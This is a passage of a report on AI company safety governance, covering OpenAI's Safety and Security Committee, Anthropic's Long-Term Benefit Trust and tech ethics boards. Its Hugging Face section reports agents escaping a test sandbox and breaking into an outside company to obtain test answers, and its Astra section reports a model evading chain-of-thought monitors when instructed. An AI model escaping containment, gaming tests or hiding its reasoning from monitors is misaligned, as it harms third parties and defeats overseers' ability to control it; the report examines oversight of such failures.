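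Kolter seems to read the phrase broadly. He told O'Brien that the committee dealt with the whole range of safety questions about widely used AI systems, from cyberattacks and biological weapons to chatbots' effects on mental health. If Kolter and OpenAI's managers disagreed about whether a decision needed the committee's approval, the answer would probably depend on the contract's unpublished wording rather than on what he said in an interview.

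### Two requests for a delay

In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the SSC had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. On 12 May 2026 he answered the question under oath, as a witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", he said, according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. He said the committee had many other times asked for information or more data before its final review, and that this had also ended up delaying a model. He also said the committee had met no pushback. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial from the courtroom, also reported the two formal requests.

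This is some of the best public evidence that a safety researcher in one of these seats changed what a frontier AI company did. The testimony helped OpenAI's defence, so Kolter may have been inclined to present the committee as effective. But he gave a specific number under oath, and Not For Private Gain, which had little reason to favour OpenAI, accepted that his testimony showed OpenAI had honoured the committee's power over releases.

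The committee's requests for data may have had more effect than its formal requests. If a model cannot launch before the committee's final review, a question that takes the staff two weeks to answer may delay the launch by two weeks, without a vote or a confrontation. Outsiders can easily miss this influence. It also depends on members who know what to ask, which is a good argument for appointing someone like Kolter.

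The lack of pushback is harder to interpret. Managers may respect the committee's judgement, or the committee may have asked only for delays that managers could easily accept. Kolter spoke of requesting delays, although the SSC can require them. No public account describes the committee blocking a launch that management wanted. In 2023 the board clearly had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but the dismissal was reversed within days after the staff and Microsoft opposed it. As far as outsiders know, the SSC's power to halt a release has not faced similar opposition.

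The delays came before May 2026 and presumably after September 2024, when the committee gained its authority. Very little else about them is public. A delay could mean three days to finish a test report or three months to fix a dangerous fault. OpenAI's own safety staff may have wanted the extra time and used the committee to get it. Even then, the committee could have mattered, because employees who ask for a delay are in a stronger position when someone above the chief executive can order one.

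OpenAI could clear up much of this by naming the models and describing the reasons once they no longer reveal a security weakness. Confidentiality is a good reason to keep quiet about a model that is about to launch, but a weaker one when the model has been on the market for a year.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find the answers to the test. About 1,200 agents had coordinated, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to a letter from Representative Casar's office.

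OpenAI had missed several warnings. Casar and other members of Congress wrote that agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that an internal team noticed unauthorised access of this kind about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. In early July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its hacking tests three days later. OpenAI has since acknowledged that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier.

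No public evidence shows whether the SSC knew of any of these warnings. On 9 September 2026, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI when the committee had learned of the breaches and what role it had played. The company's earlier statements covered only the aftermath. In July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the SSC was overseeing its review of the incident and receiving regular briefings on new controls, which the company was imposing even though they slowed its research somewhat.

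It seems unlikely that anyone told the committee in May or June. The employees who saw the warnings did not think them serious enough to stop a test, so they would have had little reason to alert four part-time directors. Kolter's right to information might not have helped, because it covers what OpenAI Group's board receives, and the managers may not have told that board either. OpenAI's earlier directors had a similar problem with the early test of GPT-4 in India. If the SSC did hear about the June alert and let the tests continue, it had the information it needed and misjudged it, which would reflect worse on its members.

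The incident also raises the question of whether the committee's remit covers models that are not meant for release. Its best-known power is to halt releases, and a committee that reviewed models only before launch would not have reviewed one of the two models involved. OpenAI said that model, the more capable of the two, was an internal research prototype it never intended to release. Axios reported that it was the main driver of the intrusion.

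On paper, the SSC's authority extends to internal testing. The memorandum refers to model "development and deployment", and the SSC's approval right covers OpenAI Group's safety-related actions in both. The SSC can require mitigation up to and including halting a release, and stopping a test for a few weeks is surely a milder step. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also supports this reading, since it requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the highest level of risk, whether or not the company plans to release it.

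The committee's routine work, however, seems to focus on launches. OpenAI promised it briefings on the safety tests for major releases, and Kolter described delays that arose before a final review. An internal test has no launch date, so it doesn't automatically come before the committee. OpenAI could fix this by requiring staff to tell the committee within hours whenever a model gets out of a test environment. It may already have such a rule, but it hasn't announced one.

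The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with California's AI safety law and European rules, could make internal testing easier to neglect. Not For Private Gain pointed out that it mostly covers models deployed outside the company, while the Preparedness Framework also covers those OpenAI uses internally. California can fine OpenAI for breaking the newer framework. The SSC is therefore most needed for internal models, where the company faces less pressure from that law.

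### The release of Astra

Seven weeks after the break-in became public, OpenAI... had already released a much better hacker.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the first model the company rated Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

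Under the framework, an internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the SSC oversees the decision. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the break-in and held back one large training run until 28 August. It also delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, which it judged sufficient on 1 September.

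The case for release was fairly strong. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, targeted the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of the harmful hacking requests in a set designed to get past its safeguards, up from 59% for the older model.

But Astra was harder to monitor. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling this text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI responded that Astra was less likely to break safety restrictions in the first place. That is reassuring only as far as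 the tests of Astra's behaviour are reliable, and monitoring exists partly because such tests can miss things.

Neither statement mentioned the SSC. Since the committee has an approval right, it presumably either approved the release or chose not to stop it. It may also have asked for some of the delay, though the break-in alone gave management ample reason to slow down. Nobody outside knows whether its members discussed the loss of monitorability or disagreed about it.

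They also had no finished rules to work from. OpenAI had meant to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Not For Private Gain noted that the company had classified Astra as Critical without doing so. OpenAI had announced in August that it would revise the framework. With the relevant standards still unwritten, the SSC's power to stop a model that passes the company's thresholds was especially important.

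On 28 September OpenAI held back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Newsday's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence in completing tasks against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The company attributed the delay to concerns raised by its researchers, not to the committee. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, at a time of growing pressure on the industry. OpenAI can evidently postpone a launch without an order from the committee, which makes it harder to credit the committee with any particular delay.

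### Staff, time and divided loyalties

Not For Private Gain's main practical criticism was that the SSC consists entirely of part-time directors and has no known staff of its own. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mainly for grant-making and general operations, and still had no chief executive in September. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode, one of the coalition's authors, had raised the issue almost a year earlier, telling O'Brien that he was cautiously optimistic about Kolter's committee, particularly if it could hire staff.

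Kolter testified that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI, and the committee has regular contact with the safety teams, so its five directors don't need to repeat the specialists' work. But those specialists work for the managers whose decisions the committee oversees. Even two or three people who answered only to the committee could read incident logs and interview the staff on call, and they might have noticed in June that agents kept escaping from their tests.

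The Foundation could probably get such people by asking. The memorandum obliges OpenAI Group to supply the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable. So if the SSC really has no staff, that is the Foundation's choice, not a limit in the agreements. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, may see little need for such staff. Asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the business was the part of OpenAI that ensured safety. That was a fair answer to a question about research, but it left out the nonprofit's duty to oversee the business.

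Before Christiano joined, three of the safety committee's four members were also directors of OpenAI Group. D'Angelo also has a business interest, because he runs Quora, whose chatbot platform Poe is a major OpenAI customer. The mission-only duty is meant to deal with such conflicts, and D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, so management can't count on his vote. People who sit on both boards also know more about the business. But directors who have approved OpenAI Group's plans and budgets may find it awkward to halt a product those plans depend on.

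OpenAI does not seem to have answered the coalition's report directly. Christiano's appointment dealt with one of the report's complaints and gave the committee a second specialist in AI safety. If the other members have stayed, two of the committee's five members now have no seat on OpenAI Group's board. The OpenAI Foundation did not mention any staff for the committee when it announced the appointment.

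The coalition also wanted OpenAI to explain the SSC's work in its first annual report on progress towards its mission, which the memorandum requires OpenAI Group to publish. No report had appeared by September 2026, and there is no clear sign of one since, although the first year ended in late October. Even if published, the report might reveal little about the SSC, because the memorandum requires it to demonstrate progress towards the mission but not to describe what the SSC did or when it learned of an incident.

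### California's lawsuit

In November 2026 California sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the break-in and similar incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the break-in was foreseeable, that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and that it broke its own safety policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and then refused to give investigators the details. No court has ruled on these allegations.

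OpenAI disputes that it hid its failures. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company pointed out that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations. OpenAI also said the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had found. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models broke into outside systems during tests. Those disclosures make OpenAI's failure less unusual, but they don't explain why its tests continued after the June alert.

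The office of Rob Bonta, the attorney general who is suing, negotiated the SSC's powers a year earlier. He is suing under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than for breach of the memorandum, so a court could decide the case without ruling on whether the SSC did its job. The state can still seek internal documents as the case proceeds, and the committee's minutes from May to July 2026 would show whether anyone had told its members that the agents were getting out.

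## Does Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust give safety researchers power?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove company directors, but none of its trustees is now a technical AI safety researcher. Paul Christiano, the only one among the first five trustees, left in 2024. The Trust can't order Anthropic to delay a release, as OpenAI's SSC can at OpenAI, but its power over the board may matter more in the long run. So far the trustees have used that power to appoint experienced executives, and there is no public sign that they have ever made Anthropic do something its managers opposed.

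### How the Trust works

Anthropic wrote an early version of the Trust, then called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its 2021 investor agreements. It spent the next two years improving the legal structure, with lawyers and governance scholars looking for weaknesses, and announced the finished Trust in 2023.

The Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, so its trustees must serve a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. Its purpose, which is also Anthropic's, is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. In an ordinary trust, beneficiaries can sue trustees who neglect them. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who worked on the design, explains that the company can enforce this trust agreement, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough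 shares for long enough. If the trustees neglected the public, the company and its investors would be best placed to sue, but they might not object to the neglect.

The Trust's power comes from a special class of stock, Class T, which has no economic value but carries the right to elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. At first the trustees could elect one of five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money, and Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years. The company thought a young business works best when few people govern it and needs more checks as its effects on the world grow.

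The trustees own no Anthropic shares. They serve one-year terms and elect their successors in consultation with the company. The short terms make it easy to replace a trustee who loses interest, but they also let the other trustees drop a troublesome one within a year without giving a reason.

The trustees receive advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a blog post based on the company's certificate of incorporation, the legal document that sets out the rights of each class of stock, gives two examples of such actions, transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the company's shares. With notice, the trustees can press their directors to stop such a deal. Neither example covers the ordinary launch of a model.

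The trustees have other ways to learn about models, including through Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company tests new models and what safeguards they need. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic promised to share test results promptly with the board and the Trust, and to consult the Trust before the board approved any change to the policy. The trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially about AI's risks and its effects on society, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. The leaders can ignore this advice, but they know that the trustees can replace much of the board.

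Anthropic expected most changes to the Trust to need the trustees' agreement, but it also included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the Trust gains power. Anthropic added these provisions because it saw the Trust as an experiment, and people rarely get something like this right on the first try. That is sensible, but stockholders could also use them against trustees who were doing their job well.

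### Power over people and power over releases

If a trustee learned on a Monday that Anthropic planned to release a poorly tested model that Friday, the trustee could call the chief executive, Dario Amodei, or the directors the Trust had elected. If those directors formed a majority and agreed with the trustee, they could order a delay. Otherwise, the trustees would have to replace some of them with people willing to overrule management, and customers would have been using the model for weeks by the time the new directors had learned enough to vote.

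OpenAI's SSC could require a delay itself. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes Anthropic's Trust as able to stop company decisions too, but it seems able to do so only indirectly, through its directors. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic explicitly denied, in the prospectus for its share offering, that the trustees have authority over day-to-day management or strategy.

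The Trust's power is better suited to problems that develop slowly. In 2023, Anthropic gave the examples of making sure its leaders had incentives to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, or to protect them from theft by foreign governments, instead of putting first place in the market above everything else. If a chief executive neglected security for years without launching anything obviously dangerous, a board majority could dismiss them, but a committee that can only halt releases could do little.

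Class T stock is also more secure than the SSC's mandate, which rests on a board resolution. Anthropic's board can't take away the Trust's right to elect directors just by passing a resolution. But no attorney general negotiated the Trust's terms, so if Anthropic and its stockholders weaken the Trust, no state official has a signed agreement to enforce.

### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. The trustees have filled the vacancies since then.

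| Trustee | Main position when appointed | Served |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive, Clinton Health Access Initiative | Since 2023 |
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive, RAND Corporation | 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder, Alignment Research Center | 2023–2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive, Evidence Action, a global health charity | 2023–2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim chief executive, Effective Ventures US, a charity | 2023–2026 |
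| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive, Center for a New American Security, a think tank | Since 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; former California Supreme Court justice | January–August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist; former chair of the Federal Reserve | Since July 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Professor of physics and astronomy, Harvard University | Since October 2026 |

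The two trustees who knew most about AI risk were the first to leave. Christiano is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and nobody with a similar background has replaced him on the Trust, which still had an empty seat in October 2026.

Trustees are supposed to be independent of Anthropic's management, but Cuéllar left the trust after about seven months to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that he went easy on the company while he was a trustee. Still, a trustee who hopes for a senior job at Anthropic has a reason not to annoy the people who could offer it. A rule that former trustees must wait two years before joining the company would remove most of that incentive with few drawbacks.

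Stubbs is a distinguished academic scientist who shared in the discovery that the universe's expansion is speeding up. He belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, praised him for following evidence even when it went against the prevailing view in his field, which is a useful quality in a trustee. He writes about AI as a scientist who uses it, including about how hard it is to reproduce research when a model gives different answers to the same question.

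He also had dealings with Anthropic before he joined. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that, as senior adviser on AI to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, he helped the faculty get access to leading models, including Claude, and that he left that role only weeks before joining the Trust. Helping a university obtain a product is a weak tie compared with owning shares. When the newspaper asked him for comment, he referred all questions to Anthropic, which is perhaps more telling. Answering them himself or passing them to Shah would have been a small but real sign of the Trust's independence.

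### The directors they elected

By April 2026 the Trust had elected four directors. Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur, joined the board in 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, joined in May 2025, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official and finance chief of Microsoft, joined in February 2026. Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, joined that April. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, who represented investors. The board had grown to seven seats, so Narasimhan's arrival gave the Trust's directors their first majority, about a year before the deadline Anthropic had set in 2023.

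The majority lasted about a month. Kreps resigned in May, and the trustees had not replaced him when loops described the board in early October. The Trust had elected three of the six remaining directors. Under the certificate, the chief executive breaks a tie if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the vote. So for at least four months, if the Trust's directors had opposed the other three over a model launch, Amodei would have broken the tie.

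Boards rarely split so neatly, and the trustees could have restored their majority by filling the empty seat. Only they could fill it, yet they left it empty while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and admitting that its models had broken into outside computer systems. The trustees would surely have hurried if they had thought a confrontation was likely, so the delay suggests that neither they nor the managers expected a close vote.

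The Trust's selection of directors is the clearest evidence that it uses its powers, but it's hard to say that these choices changed anything. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan are the kind of people any large technology company might recruit to its board before a share offering. The trustees may have rejected candidates whom management preferred, or chosen people more willing to challenge Amodei than he would have liked, but neither the trustees nor the company has described such a disagreement.

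### An oversight body without safety researchers

None of the four current trustees or the directors the Trust elected is a technical AI safety researcher. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

That description is fair, though good governance can help with safety. Bernanke dealt with a financial crisis in which banks had taken risks that fell on everyone else, which is close to the problem Anthropic says the Trust exists to solve. Narasimhan leads a company that can't sell a drug until regulators have examined the trial results, so he is probably more skeptical than most executives of a confident summary of a safety test. He and Liddell were the two members of the board's safety and risk committee in October 2026, according to KSL's *Who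 controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report on the share offering.

Generalists lack the expertise to judge whether the tests were any good. A technical researcher might notice that a model behaved well only because it detected that it was being tested, or that the testers had not tried hard enough to make it misbehave. A generalist can ask whether these things happened but has to rely on someone else to evaluate the answer, and at Anthropic that would usually be the staff. Dario Amodei, the director with the strongest background in safety research, co-wrote the influential 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but he is also the chief executive whom the other directors are supposed to oversee.

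Outside experts could fill part of the gap. According to *The Filing*, a 2026 blog post on thesythesis.ai, the Trust can request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. If so, the trustees can get technical advice that doesn't come from management, though its value would depend on how often they request it and whether the reviewers see everything the staff see. But a reviewer reports on the questions in the contract, whereas a trustee with Christiano's experience could raise a question that nobody had thought to ask.

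Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023 as a body with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and used the same words in its 2026 prospectus. The trustees fit the last three well enough, but the claim of AI safety expertise now holds only if it includes people who learned about the subject as trustees or through policy work. The trustees could fix this by appointing a safety researcher, since they choose their own successors and have had vacancies to fill.

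### Could stockholders overrule the trustees?

The best-known argument that the Trust is weak is *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) by Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks AI companies' safety commitments. He pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. He didn't claim to have shown that the Trust was powerless. He objected that Anthropic cited the Trust as a reason to believe the company would put safety above profit, without showing that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked.

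The trustees' power depends heavily on how large a supermajority of voting shares is needed to remove it. At 85%, a few founders could block removal even if every investor wanted it, whereas at 60%, founders and large investors could together remove the Trust's powers quickly. A low threshold could restrain the trustees even without a vote, because they would know the figure and avoid a fight they expected to lose, though outsiders would think they were content.

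Commenters on Stein-Perlman's post argued about the investors' power. One thought that a pause of months or years would amount to leaving the race to build advanced AI, and that Google and Amazon would not have invested unless they had more power to prevent this than the Trust or the employees did. Another replied that if the possible gains are large enough, people do invest in ventures they think might fail completely. The reply seems right. Google and Amazon also had other reasons to invest, since Anthropic buys computing power from both. We can therefore learn little from their investment about how the failsafe works.

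Reassuringly, by September 2026 the certificate of incorporation allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary shares only with the Trust's consent, and it gave other stockholders no way to override the trustees. Loops inferred that the failsafe must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. A separate voting agreement, also not public, could have obliged the trustees to choose directors in particular ways. Companies usually keep agreements with investors private, but Anthropic, unlike most, cited its agreements as a protection for humanity. It could have settled much of the argument in 2023 by publishing both documents with the commercial secrets removed.

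Anthropic defended the design partly by calling the Trust an experiment that it was not ready to recommend to others. It also argued that most daily decisions involve no conflict between profit and the public good, so a Trust that seldom intervenes may be working as intended. In a statement that Anthropic published when he left, Zach Robinson wrote that he had been impressed by how well the leaders' commitment to safety had endured as the company grew. He had seen more than any outsider, but people seldom criticise an organisation in a farewell note it publishes, and he did not mention any decision that the trustees had changed.

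### What the share offering changed

Anthropic filed its prospectus for potential investors on 26 October 2026. It closed the sale on 20 November, having sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The buyers acquired very little control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the Trust would elect a majority of the board, while a single new share, Class F, would give the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

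The directors the Trust elects make up a majority of the board's "authorized" members, a count that includes empty seats. The trustees can still lose their majority of sitting directors by leaving a seat vacant, as they did in May.

The co-founders hold the Class F share through a jointly owned company. Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that issuing more stock can't dilute the share, and that if no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of public stockholders. The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven co-founders in it for 90 days. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have no vote except where the law requires one.

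These changes ease one worry about the Trust but strengthen another. Stein-Perlman's readers feared that big investors would overpower the trustees if a safety decision cost too much. Those investors now have almost no votes, and a Wall Street fund that buys ordinary shares can't outvote the founders. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that the new stock was meant to protect the founders from outside shareholders.

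The founders include the chief executive, the president and several other senior managers, whom the Trust is meant to hold to account. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Employees have their own class of stock, Class E, which carries votes on a few matters and no economic rights. If he is right, the trustees are more secure when the managers are resisting pressure from investors than when the managers themselves are the problem.

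The employees' vote could still protect the Trust. Many people joined Anthropic because they care about safety, and they might refuse to help the founders remove trustees who had objected to a reckless launch. But most of OpenAI's staff sided with Altman in 2023, when they had a lot of money at stake, and Anthropic employees' shares have now traded at a valuation of more than a trillion dollars. To win the vote, trustees would have to make their case to the staff early and in detail, which they could hardly do if they kept their disagreements with management private.

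The offering also made Anthropic a "controlled company" under the rules of Nasdaq, where its shares trade, because the Trust controls most of the board seats. Unlike most listed companies, controlled companies don't need an independent committee to nominate directors, and Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. Although the Trust was designed to make the board more independent, its control of most seats allowed an executive to join this committee. Her seat matters less for the directors the trustees elect than it would at an ordinary company, but it still gives management a formal place in discussions about who should govern.

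The trustees' position should become stronger when the founders leave. Mowshowitz expected the Trust to run Anthropic once the Class F share disappears, since nobody would then hold a guaranteed majority of the other votes. At that point, according to the Reuters report, the board will divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, so that a hostile buyer cannot replace them all at once. Under Anthropic's plans, directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose even if someone with no commitment to the mission held the Class T stock.

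Jesse Fried, a corporate law professor at Harvard, has argued that people should judge such structures over decades instead of by the people in charge today. Fortune (2026) quoted him, discussing OpenAI, as saying that designers must "imagine successors who are not as congenial". By that standard, the Trust's design looks better than its record so far, because the design may matter most under a future chief executive. The same standard also makes it more worrying that the trustees choose their own successors. If each group of trustees prefers people who get along with management, the Trust could have no trustees who want to use its full control by the time it has it.

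### The promise to pause

The Responsible Scaling Policy is the best test of the Trust's influence on a particular decision. When Anthropic introduced the policy in 2023, it committed to pausing the training or release of more capable models if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 Anthropic removed the unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

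The policy had required the board to consult the Trust before approving changes, so the trustees should have had a chance to comment. Their formal position was not strong, because the directors the Trust had elected made up at most half of the board in February, before Narasimhan joined in April. Cuéllar had been a trustee for only a few weeks, and no trustee had Christiano's technical background. The trustees may have supported the change, argued against it and lost, or persuaded Anthropic to keep some safeguard it would otherwise have dropped. They do not seem to have explained their view in public.

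Later events suggest that the trustees accepted it. When the Trust gained its majority in April, its directors could have tried to restore the old commitments, or at least to replace them with a promise to pause in a narrower set of cases, but Anthropic didn't restore them. Mowshowitz found that in the October prospectus the company was willing to let outside evaluators work inside it, but would not slow its most advanced research unless the rest of the industry did too. The trustees may have wanted more and feared that stockholders would use the failsafe, but trustees preparing to fight would probably not have left a board seat empty all summer.

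The trustees' acceptance of the change doesn't prove that Anthropic had co-opted them. Serious people who worry about AI disagree over whether one company pausing alone would help, and the argument against it is strongest when rivals are only a few months behind. A trustee who had first heard of Anthropic that year might have reached the same conclusion. Still, the commitment to pause mattered because keeping it would have lost the company money and market position when other companies did not follow. Its removal was an occasion for the trustees to tell the public why they agreed, or that they didn't.

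The change became part of a broader attack on Anthropic's reputation just before its shares began trading. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit focused on catastrophic AI risks, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused the company of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's report that month, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The organisers also cited the dropped commitments to pause. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

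Some signatories were safety researchers who thought Anthropic should slow down, while others wanted faster AI development and presumably objected more to the company's warnings than to its research. So the number of signatures is poor evidence that Anthropic is less safe than its competitors. The company's own prospectus gives firmer support to the charge about self-improving AI. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic made this kind of AI the core of its business plan and told investors that the company would lose to its rivals without it.

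Anthropic's general answer, which it also gave for removing the commitments, is that it can do more for safety at the front of the field than by dropping out, and that restraint has to apply to everyone. If that is the company's settled strategy, the trustees' most important job is to decide when it has stopped making sense. They would need to know what evidence would persuade them, such as a model that its own developers could no longer monitor, and to have directors ready to act on it. The trustees could publish those conditions now without revealing anything about Anthropic's products, which would make it harder for later trustees to ignore such evidence.

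## What have professors and expert panels achieved at other companies?

Outside experts have changed products at technology companies, though mostly where the company gave up little. Axon, which sells equipment to the police, took its ethics board's advice on face recognition in 2019. In 2022 it announced Taser-armed drones against the board's advice, and most of the board's members left within days. Google closed an external AI council nine days after announcing it. DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, let independent reviewers inspect its health business and publish what they found, until it handed the business to Google. None of these panels could block a decision. Professors on ordinary company boards do have votes. Economists have studied them in some detail, but mainly for their effect on company performance.

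| | Axon's AI ethics board | Google's advisory council | DeepMind Health's reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | April 2018 to June 2022 | 26 March to 4 April 2019 | 2016 to 2018 |
| Members | 11 in 2019, later 12 | 8 | 9 |
| Who chose them | Axon chose the first; existing members approved later ones | Google | DeepMind |
| Powers | Advice | Advice | Advice, with a budget to hire experts |
| Publication | Its own reports, but nothing about unreleased products without Axon's agreement | A report planned for the end of 2019 | Annual reports, with no secrecy agreement |

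### Axon's ethics board

Axon, known as Taser until 2017, makes stun guns, body cameras and the software that stores the cameras' footage. It claims that more than 95% of American state and local police agencies use its technology, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Its ethics board included law professors, computer scientists, former police chiefs and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher at OpenAI.

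The members could only advise, but Axon promised to discuss ethically risky products with them before launch, and to describe the data behind its algorithms and the ways people might misuse them. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) also sets out a limited secrecy agreement, under which members kept quiet about products in development but could discuss them freely once Axon had made them public. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two annual meetings. It also gave $20,000 to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University, to staff the board, so these part-time advisers had staff support that OpenAI's SSC is not known to have. Barry Friedman, the law professor who directed the centre, sat on the board and later chaired it.

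Face recognition took up much of the board's time. In June 2019 the members concluded that the technology was too unreliable to justify using it on body cameras, partly because it made more mistakes with women and people of colour. They asked Axon to commit not to develop face matching, which identifies people by comparing their faces with a database, and Axon agreed. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, said the company would not sell face matching on its cameras "at this time", according to Complex's *Taser company Axon isn't down with cops using facial recognition tech*.

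Axon gave up little by making this concession. It had told the board that nobody at the company was working on putting face matching into a product, and a body camera's battery could not have powered continuous scanning for a whole shift. About 40 civil rights groups had also written to the board in April 2018, calling real-time face recognition on body cameras categorically unethical. Axon might well have stayed out of the business for a while without an ethics board. Still, it was a major supplier, and its public commitment was harder to drop quietly than an unannounced decision to wait would have been.

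The commitment lasted about six years. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that could recognise about 7,000 people on watch lists, the Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested* reported. Smith said the technology had become much more accurate, which was one of the board's conditions. The board had also wanted it to work equally well for people of all races, but Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and angle could still reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people. Friedman said Axon should disclose its evaluations. If the old board had still existed, its members could have asked for these before the trial began.

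The office of Alberta's privacy commissioner warned that it had not approved the Edmonton trial. The police replied that they had to submit an assessment but did not need permission, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. So outside regulation was too weak to replace even an advisory board.

The board's members also took credit for Axon withdrawing a tool that collected data from social media. That may be better evidence of influence than the face recognition decision, because Axon gave up something it had already built. But the claim comes from the members, and they did not describe how the withdrawal came about.

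### The armed drones

The board spent more than a year considering Axon's idea for a drone that carried a Taser. In spring 2022 it voted 8–4 against even a small trial in which police would have used the drone only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. Within weeks, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Smith announced that Axon would develop Taser drones for schools and other public places, linked to AI surveillance cameras. The board had never considered that use. Axon's operating principles required it to consult the members first, and Friedman told The Markup that he had "begged Rick not to go public" without doing so.

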